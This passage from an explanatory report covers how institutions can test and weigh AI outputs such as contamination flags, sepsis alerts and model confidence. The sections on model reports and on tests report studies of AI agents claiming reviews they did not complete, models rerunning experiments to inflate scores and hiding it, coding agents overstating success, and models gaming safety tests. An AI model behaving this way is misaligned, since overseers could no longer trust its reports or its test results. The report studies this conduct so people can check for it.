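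The trial also does not show how the same software would perform in other roles. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial provides no evidence about letting software clear women without a human reader. ScreenTrustCAD tested a different AI product as a replacement for one of two radiologists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist with AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250, which was enough to establish non-inferiority. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, radiologists who were already reading alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support.

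*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines the three studies into a single estimate of 13% more cancers found, with a plausible range from 17% fewer to 55% more. It rightly advises readers not to use this figure, because the studies asked different questions. A hospital choosing a role for its software needs evidence that compares the software in that role with the hospital's current practice.

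### Veto and default decision

A veto enforces one of the two rules for combining warnings. If the agency may not release a flagged consignment, it is following the either rule and will hold 93 contaminated consignments and 131 clean ones. If it may not hold an unflagged consignment, it is following the both rule and will hold 47 contaminated consignments and 5 clean ones. An institution that gives an AI output a veto should therefore specify which outcome the output can block and what lifts the block, such as a clean laboratory result. Without a way to lift the block, staff with good evidence that the tool is wrong cannot act on that evidence.

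Under a default with human override, the AI output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. If nobody ever intervened, the food agency would hold 85 contaminated consignments and 90 clean ones. Overrides can improve or worsen this result. If officers released every flagged consignment that passed inspection, they would be right 69% of the time, but they would release 38 contaminated consignments along with 86 clean ones. With each miss counted as 4 units of loss, the overrides would add 153 units and prevent only 86.

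An agency can't judge its overrides by how often they turn out to be right. Officers should override a hold only when their other evidence brings the probability of contamination below the action threshold. Two clean inspections lower that probability to about 17%, which is low enough to justify releasing the consignment.

The default role also raises the question of who really makes the decision. An officer who can override the tool but almost never does has formal authority but little influence. This can have legal consequences in the EU, as the Court of Justice showed in its December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (case C-634/21).

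SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells these scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had used them. It gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

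EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The German court handling the woman's case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The EU court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

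Part of its reasoning was practical. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the person could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made the decision, or from the lender, which would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, an institution can't escape these rules by describing a score as one factor among several, because the test is how much weight the people who receive the score actually give it. The court did not put a number on "strongly". A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not prove strong reliance, since a lender might refuse the same people on other evidence. Cases where the score and the other evidence conflicted would be more informative.

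Only people have this right, so the decision to hold a company's peppers would normally fall outside it. A public body that scored benefit claimants would be much closer to SCHUFA's position. It would need either to rely on one of the exceptions, which generally come with safeguards such as a chance to contest the decision, or to ensure that its staff did not draw strongly on the scores.

### Matching the evidence to the role

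The greater an output's influence, the more evidence an institution should want before relying on it. The FDA's draft guidance for drug makers turns this idea into seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible in that context.
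5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

Model risk in the third step combines the model's influence with the decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA rates the two separately. In its example of AI checking drug vials, the influence is low but the consequence is high, so the overall risk is medium. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. In the example of AI sending trial participants home, both ratings are high and so is the overall risk. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation for such a model.

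This separation is useful because adding another test can reduce a model's influence but not how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. However, the framework's single rating for consequence, unlike an action threshold, doesn't capture the difference between the two kinds of error. Sending home a participant who then has a life-threatening reaction is far worse than keeping a healthy one under observation for 24 hours. The ratings also don't include a figure for how much influence is acceptable, so a drug maker that wanted to combine the output with other evidence would still have to calculate a weight for it.

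The guidance is not in force. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page from the agency's drug centre, still described it as a draft in June 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The centre agreed ten broader principles for AI in drug development with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the centre added guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans. Several people in charge of the FDA's AI work have also left, including its commissioner and its chief AI officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide effort.

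The draft lists what a company can do when a model fails the seventh step, and these options are useful well beyond drugs. The company can test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. The food agency could do this if it decided that a trial with 20 contaminated consignments was too small to justify holding goods on a flag alone. Until it had tested the tool on more cases, it could use the flags to choose which containers to open first and leave inspectors to decide which goods to hold.

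## Measuring reliability on the institution's own cases

The calculations so far use assumed error rates for the tool. A real agency would have to measure those rates on its own consignments, and would get a range for each. If the ranges are too wide, the agency can't tell whether a flag should change its decision.

### Setting up the test

Before testing the tool, the agency needs to define the kind of case it will test. It might choose all fresh produce and shellfish arriving at its port, and count a consignment as contaminated if a laboratory finds any of a listed set of contaminants above the legal limit. It also has to decide whether to count errors by consignment or by container. If the tool scores each container separately, a consignment of five containers has five chances of a false alarm, so the error rate per consignment will differ from the rate per container.

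The agency then collects reference cases, whose true answers it can establish without the AI. The simplest way is to pick arriving consignments at random and send samples from all of them to the laboratory, regardless of what the tool or the inspector concluded. Cases that are convenient to collect may be unusually easy to judge. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a model for detecting cybercrime whose developers had found their test cases by searching for keywords. Such a test reveals little about how well the model detects cybercrime in records without those words.

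The AI must not have seen the answers to the test cases. If the vendor trained the tool on the agency's old laboratory results, it may do well on old consignments and badly on new ones. Prior exposure is harder to rule out with language models, because they learn from huge collections of text and can often search for more. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a forecasting system on past events and had to build a procedure to detect when its searches returned later news. They also tested it on questions that nobody could answer yet, which removes the problem.

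The agency can do the same by testing the tool on new arrivals and storing its output before the laboratory reports its findings. The laboratory staff shouldn't see the output either, in case it affects how they interpret a borderline result.

### What 400 consignments can show

Suppose the agency tests 400 random arrivals and gets these results.

| | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34 | 36 |
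| Not flagged | 6 | 324 |
| Total | 40 | 360 |

The tool flagged 34 of the 40 contaminated consignments, a sensitivity of 85%. It did not flag 324 of the 360 clean ones, a specificity of 90%. A different 400 consignments would have given slightly different figures. Analysts usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. Here the intervals are roughly 71% to 93% for sensitivity and 86% to 93% for specificity, so the tool may flag from 7% to 14% of clean consignments.

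The likelihood ratio of a flag is still 8.5, but it is uncertain because both rates are uncertain. Combining the worst ends of the two intervals gives about 5, and the best ends give about 13. The standard calculation gives a narrower range, about 6 to 12, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst or best together.

That range may not matter to the agency's decision, even though it seems wide. If the other figures are right, the flagged peppers that passed inspection have between a 24% and a 39% chance of being contaminated. Wherever the true chance lies between those figures, the agency should hold the peppers if its action threshold is 20% and release them if it is 40%. Only a threshold between those figures, such as 30%, would give the agency a reason to pay for a bigger test before settling its rule for such cases.

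The test is less informative about consignments the tool doesn't flag, because it contains only six misses. The chance that an unflagged consignment is contaminated could be from 0.9% to 3.7%, a fourfold difference.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points either way, the agency would need about 200 contaminated consignments, which means testing about 2,000 arrivals chosen at random.

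Splitting the results by subgroup leaves even fewer cases for each estimate. Suppose the tool caught 26 of 28 contaminated produce consignments but only 8 of 12 contaminated shellfish consignments. The intervals are 77% to 98% for produce and 39% to 86% for shellfish. They overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but the agency would be unwise to apply the overall 85% to shellfish until it has tested more shellfish consignments.

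A perfect score on a small subgroup is also weak evidence. If the tool misses a share *p* of contaminated consignments, the chance that it misses none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule of three therefore says that after no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A vendor that reports no misses in 50 cases has not ruled out a miss rate of 6%, and would need 300 cases without a miss to support a claim of less than 1%. For 12 shellfish consignments, the rule gives 25%, slightly above the exact answer of 22%, because the approximation is rougher for small samples.

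### Why published accuracy may not transfer

Local tests are slow and costly, so an institution may prefer an accuracy figure published by someone else. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system from the US health records company Epic Systems, shows how this can go wrong. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

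In 2021, University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's patients. They measured the model's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

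Part of the gap came from how each side defined a case. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

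Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, so this time its accuracy was about as high as Epic's published figures of 0.83 to 0.86, or higher.

But a hospital can't tell from an AUROC how strongly an alert indicates sepsis. To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from their rounded figures.

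| Health system | Alert threshold (0–100) | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 15 | 20% |

An alert was about four times as strong a sign of sepsis at MetroHealth as at Michigan, although the software was the same and caught the same share of cases. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Each health system had already adjusted the model to its own past patients, so a local test is still necessary after that step. Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was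 in each group. A hospital that checked only those groups would have missed how much the meaning of an alert depends on the site.

The 60% covers only some of the sepsis cases. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total.

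The 60% is also a share of patients, not of individual scores. The software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a patient counts as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. Only 25% to 44% of the individual scores in the last four hours before onset were above it. A nurse who looked at the current score once and saw no alert would have much less reassurance than the 60% suggests.

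The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers other Epic models, such as those predicting unplanned readmissions and missed appointments, and concludes that they performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in Epic's own.

General-purpose AI models raise a similar difficulty, because their published scores come from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that may have little in common with an institution's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two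 at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, all fell short of the organisation's standard for an employee. That index may be a good guide to which model to try first, but an institution would still need its own test to learn how often the model is right on its cases.

### Finding the errors that nobody checks for

After its trial, the agency will stop sending every consignment to the laboratory and will probably test only those the tool flags, since most of the contamination is there. Out of 1,000 arrivals, it would then test 175 and find 85 contaminated. The other 15 contaminated consignments, which the tool missed, would go to the shops, and nobody would record them as errors. The agency's records would therefore show no misses, even if the tool deteriorated and began to miss 50 in every 100 contaminated consignments.

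Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for situations where an institution learns the true answer only for cases it handled in a certain way. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) mentions the example of courts, which can find out how a defendant would behave after release only if a judge releases that defendant.

The sepsis study has a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated doesn't appear. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order those cultures and antibiotics, which would make the alert look right. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model came into use, which suggests this effect was small. Running the model without alerts would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on it for patient care.

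The agency can repair its records by also testing a random sample of the unflagged consignments. Suppose it tests 100 of the 825 and finds 2 contaminated. At that rate, about 16 of the 825 are contaminated, so the tool has caught 85 of about 101, a sensitivity of 84%. With only two cases, though, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. If the agency continues at the same rate until 10,000 consignments have arrived, it will have tested 1,000 unflagged ones and found about 18 contaminated. The range then narrows to between 78% and 90%.

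Even if checks of the first 100 had found nothing, by the rule of three up to 3% of the unflagged consignments could still have been contaminated, and the tool's sensitivity could have been as low as 77%.

Random selection allows the agency to draw conclusions about the 725 unflagged consignments it didn't test. If officers picked the 100 themselves, the result might reflect their hunches or whichever containers were easiest to reach. The agency also needs to protect the audit's funding in its own budget process, because a programme that runs 100 laboratory tests to find two bad consignments will look wasteful to anyone who judges it by the number of seizures.

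Institutions can combine random audits with targeted checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns researchers who use AI to label records, criticises the common practice of checking only the records that the AI flagged. When there are too many records to read them all, it recommends that a person read those the AI marked as positive or ambiguous, those where another data field disagrees with the AI, and a random sample of the rest. It also warns against hasty conclusions. In one of its examples, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, which was too few to judge which kind of error mattered more.

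*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines a way to learn more from a limited number of audited answers when the AI is a language model. The researchers sort the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence, check a random sample from each band, and weight each band's accuracy by its share of all the answers. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it is used only to sort the answers.

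They simulated audits of the model GPT-5.5 on exam questions, where its true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checked answers, the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points if each band contributed in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points if every band contributed equally, because many of the checked answers then came from nearly empty bands. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so the food agency would lose little accuracy by using one.

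Using a second AI to check the first may not reduce human checking much, because people have to measure the checker's error rates too. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of models on the exam questions. Only 6 needed fewer human-checked answers than auditing the first model directly, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the checker would have taken about four times as many human-checked answers as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. When most answers are correct, a checker can score well by accepting nearly everything, even if it catches few errors.

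### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A language model can state how confident it is in each answer, but that figure can be too high or too low for an institution to use directly. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, to state their confidence in their answers to several sets of questions. Their average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on difficult ones, which are the kind an institution is most likely to want help with.

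ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

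Newer models are still overconfident. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on a set of questions that included images, and all eight were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 percentage points and the worst model by 60.

Results differ widely between tasks, which these averages don't show. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5 on questions that required it to find evidence. In one condition, the model gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. It gave 20 answers a confidence in the 80s, averaging 86%, but only 13 of those were right. The sample is small, but it suggests overconfidence, because the interval for accuracy runs from 43% to 82%, below the average confidence of 86%.

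On a different task, the same model's confidence was almost useless for judging whether it was right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell which answer a teenager had written. The correlation between Fable 5's confidence and being right was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The correlation was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a little more confident when it was wrong. Models can also be too cautious. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge their forecasts towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%.

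An institution should therefore test the AI's stated confidence on its own reference cases. If answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time, it can treat "90%" as 70%. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares several ways of making such corrections. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, a standard method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.6 percentage points to 4.0. But the correction didn't make confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Both before and after it, a right answer had about an 81% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one.

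Another method in the same comparison cut the gap to 0.4 points, but the 81% fell to 58%, not much better than chance. A small gap can also come from stating nearly the same figure every time, as the tool did when it gave every consignment a 10% chance of contamination. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) raises this possibility for Claude Opus 4.8, which had a calibration error of about 2 points on research-level proofs. A checker accepted about 2% of those proofs.

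### What a model's account of its work is worth

AI systems that carry out long tasks usually finish with a report of what they did, which could save an institution a lot of checking if it were reliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, then compared the final reports with logs of which files had been opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

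The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened everything. A reader who took the claim as a sign of thoroughness would have given too much weight to the weakest reviews.

Reports of research results can mislead too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until luck improved their scores, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated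 how original the methods were. The Epoch researchers had to check every result themselves. The experiment covered only one very hard task, so reports on routine work may well be more accurate.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that the model overstated its success in 69% of inaccurate claims. One model reported a job as done after its changes had passed 225 tests, although it had sent them to the wrong place. The tests were real but didn't cover what the user had asked for.

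Institutions can use logs like those Smyth and colleagues used to check part of a model's work. If a language model summarises the paperwork for the peppers and reports no problems, the agency can have ordinary software confirm from the logs that the model opened every certificate. This doesn't prove that the summary is right, but the check is easy to run and doesn't depend on the model's own account.

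### From tests to real use

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that AI models increasingly suspect when someone is testing them. Their test results may therefore not match how they behave in real use.

Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An institution therefore can't correct a test record by subtracting a fixed amount for the model's suspicion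 that it is being tested.

The food agency's flagging tool only classifies records, so it is unlikely to behave differently when it is being tested. A language model that reads the same records might, so the agency should draw its reference cases from ordinary arrivals and choose which ones to audit after the model has produced its output. The model then has nothing to distinguish an audited consignment from any other, and the agency measures its reliability on its ordinary work. The agency will have to keep measuring it anyway, because the vendor may update the model.

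## Testing whether the AI adds information

If the agency tests the tool and the inspector separately, it won't know what to conclude when both flag the same consignment. If the two tend to be wrong about the same consignments, the second flag adds much less information than its accuracy suggests. Error correlation is the degree to which two sources err on the same cases and in the same direction. The agency can measure it only on consignments that both have judged.

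### Two flags on one consignment

Suppose an agency inspector, stricter than the one who passed the peppers, reads a consignment's records before opening the container. This inspector flags 70% of contaminated consignments and 10% of clean ones, so the inspector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 7. The tool's flag has a ratio of 8.5. If the inspector's errors are independent of the tool's, the agency can multiply the two ratios to get 59.5, and flags from both raise the probability of contamination from 10% to about 87%.

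Suppose the agency's records show that the tool and the inspector both flagged 65% of contaminated consignments and 5% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio of a double flag is then 65 divided by 5, or 13, and the probability of contamination is only about 59%. Most of the difference comes from false alarms, because independent errors would have produced a double flag on only 1% of clean consignments.

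| Result | Probability if errors are independent | Probability from joint records |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 87% | 59% |
| Only the tool flags | 24% | 31% |
| Only the inspector flags | 11% | 10% |
| Neither flags | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Assuming independence makes agreement seem more conclusive than it is, whether the two sources agree on a flag or on a pass. Suppose the agency's rule is to destroy every consignment with at least an 80% chance of contamination. If it assumed independence, it would destroy all those with two flags, even though their actual chance of contamination is below 80%, since 45 of every 110 would be clean.

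The two sources' error rates are not enough to determine which column is right. With those rates, the tool and the inspector could both flag anywhere from 55% to 70% of contaminated consignments and from none to 10% of clean ones. The chance of contamination after a double flag could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 100%. The tool's flag alone implies a 49% chance, so at the low end the inspector's flag would make contamination less likely.

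Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects these figures. If two sources have false-alarm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the share of clean cases on which both raise a false alarm is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both false alarm rates are 10%, the rate of double false alarms is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between the errors. The agency's 5% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.44, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that the two always err together. This moderate correlation makes double false alarms five times as common as they would be if the errors were unrelated.

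The agency could discover this without a huge trial. If this inspector had also judged the 400 consignments in the tool's trial, the agency could expect both to flag about 44 of them, 26 of which would be contaminated. The interval for the probability of contamination when both flag a consignment would run from about 44% to 72%, which is wide but rules out 87%.

### Accuracy and added information

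*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of an AI output on its own from the value it adds to what a person already knows. The added value can be larger. Suppose 0.1% of people have a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which might not justify treatment, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

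The added value can also be much smaller. In the model used by Amin and colleagues, each source averages pieces of evidence of equal quality. Suppose an inspector has 50 pieces and the AI output averages 40, 20 of which the inspector already has. By their formula, the output is worth only 12.5 extra pieces, even though it includes 20 new ones, because nobody can separate the new evidence from the old in a single average. An inspector who overlooked the overlap would be as confident as someone with 90 pieces while having the equivalent of 62.5.

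*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test of whether experts add information to an algorithm. The test pairs cases with similar inputs to the algorithm and repeatedly swaps the experts' judgments within pairs at random. If the real judgments fit the outcomes no better than the swapped ones, there is no sign that the experts have useful information beyond the algorithm's inputs.

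The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information the score lacked. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have decided to ignore the doctors. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a finer version of the test, which checks for added information separately within each group of cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart.

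The agency can also run the comparison in the other direction, to find out whether the tool adds information to the inspector's judgment. In every 1,000 arrivals, the inspector passes 30 contaminated consignments and 810 clean ones. The tool flags 20 of those 30 but only 45 of the 810, so it adds a lot of information about consignments the inspector has passed. It adds less about consignments the inspector has flagged, because it flags 65 of the 70 contaminated ones but also 45 of the 90 clean ones.

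### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that hardly any fixed rule for combining two good sources is safe for an institution without joint records.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more perfectly calibrated sources that each give a probability for every case. A rule turns these probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, and always gives the same answer for the same combination. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate source, whatever the cases are like. This is a low standard, but they proved that the only rules that meet it follow the same source essentially every time. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident source all fail to meet it.

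For any other rule, the proof constructs cases in which that rule fails. With averaging, for example, suppose that the agency holds a consignment if the average of the tool's and the inspector's probabilities is above 50%, and that 17 fruit consignments arrive.

| Number of consignments | True state | Tool's probability | Inspector's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clean | 40% | 80% | 60% |
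| 2 | Contaminated | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Contaminated | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Both sources are calibrated. For example, the tool gives five consignments a 40% probability of contamination, and two of them are contaminated. Averaging leads the agency to hold the three clean ones, and following the inspector alone would produce the same three errors. Following the tool alone would produce only two errors, because the agency would release all five consignments, including the two contaminated ones.

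Adding 17 shellfish consignments with the tool's and the inspector's probabilities swapped brings the total to 34. Across all 34, averaging causes six errors, while following either source alone causes five. The general proof has the same structure. A rule that doesn't always follow one source must go against each source at some combination of probabilities. For each source, Peng and colleagues build cases in which the rule is wrong at that combination, then pool all the cases so that the rule does worse than every source.

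Calibration cannot prevent this because it describes each source separately. The inspector's 80% is right on average, but every fruit consignment that gets 80% from the inspector and 40% from the tool is clean. With joint records, the agency would know this and could get all 34 consignments right.

The theorem has an exception for a source that is certain. A calibrated source is always right when it gives a probability of 0% or 100%, so any rule can safely follow it in those cases. Even 95% isn't enough, because the true frequency may be much lower when another source disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. Like Lackey's similar proposal, this works only if the second party's certainty is reliable.

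The theorem shows that without further information, following one source is the only rule that is safe for every possible set of cases. It doesn't show that combining sources usually fails. It covers only yes-or-no accuracy, with both kinds of error counted equally, and doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers. Peng and colleagues point out that under squared error, which the Brier score uses, averaging is never worse than the worst source. In the example, averaging gives a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.106 for either source alone, even though it leads to one more wrong decision. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about fixed yes-or-no rules, not a general argument against giving an AI output partial weight.

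### What joint records can show

According to Peng and colleagues, the methods with guarantees rely either on independent errors or on data about how the sources behave together. An institution can't assume that its staff and its software err independently, so it needs records of what each source concluded on the same cases and what the true answers were. Two separate trials can't provide these records, however large they are.

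A German breast screening study, reported in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, recorded both the radiologists' and the AI's results for each of 15,356 women. Like ScreenTrustCAD, it hid the AI result from the two radiologists who first read each mammogram. The AI found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found 13 that the AI had missed, including four of an aggressive type. The totals alone, 105 cancers for the radiologists and 102 for the AI, would have given little reason to add the AI. Adding it also meant recalling 149 more women, or about 15 for each extra cancer. The records are incomplete, because they would not include a cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed.

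Combining physicians' and AI's diagnoses of written cases can also improve accuracy. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 cases. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. Groups that combined physicians and models did best, and even the weakest model generally improved a group's results slightly. The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a hospital using a current model would need to measure again how much its errors overlap with physicians' errors.

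### Errors that language models share

A second AI model's opinion is not necessarily independent of the first's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An institution that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make very similar mistakes.

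The effective number of independent opinions expresses what a group of such outputs is worth. If each source's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent sources has an error variance of σ²/*n*. A correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The group is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten outputs with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more outputs hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. At a correlation of 0.2, the same ten outputs would be worth about 3.6.

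In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges with the same accuracy.

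Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9. Panels of people were about twice as independent, by a rough estimate. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine models were also worth only about two votes on another task, which had fixed answers.

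Gorbett and colleagues also found that combining models from different developers helps less than expected. They tested 15 models, using each model's internal activity to determine which claims it accepted. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Pairing a model with a less correlated one does not help if the second model makes more errors.

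The effective number also doesn't measure how often every source fails at once. If three tools tested on four cases are each wrong twice, and each pair is wrong together once, all three could be wrong together on one case or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but an institution that plans to act on unanimous outputs should still count joint failures directly.

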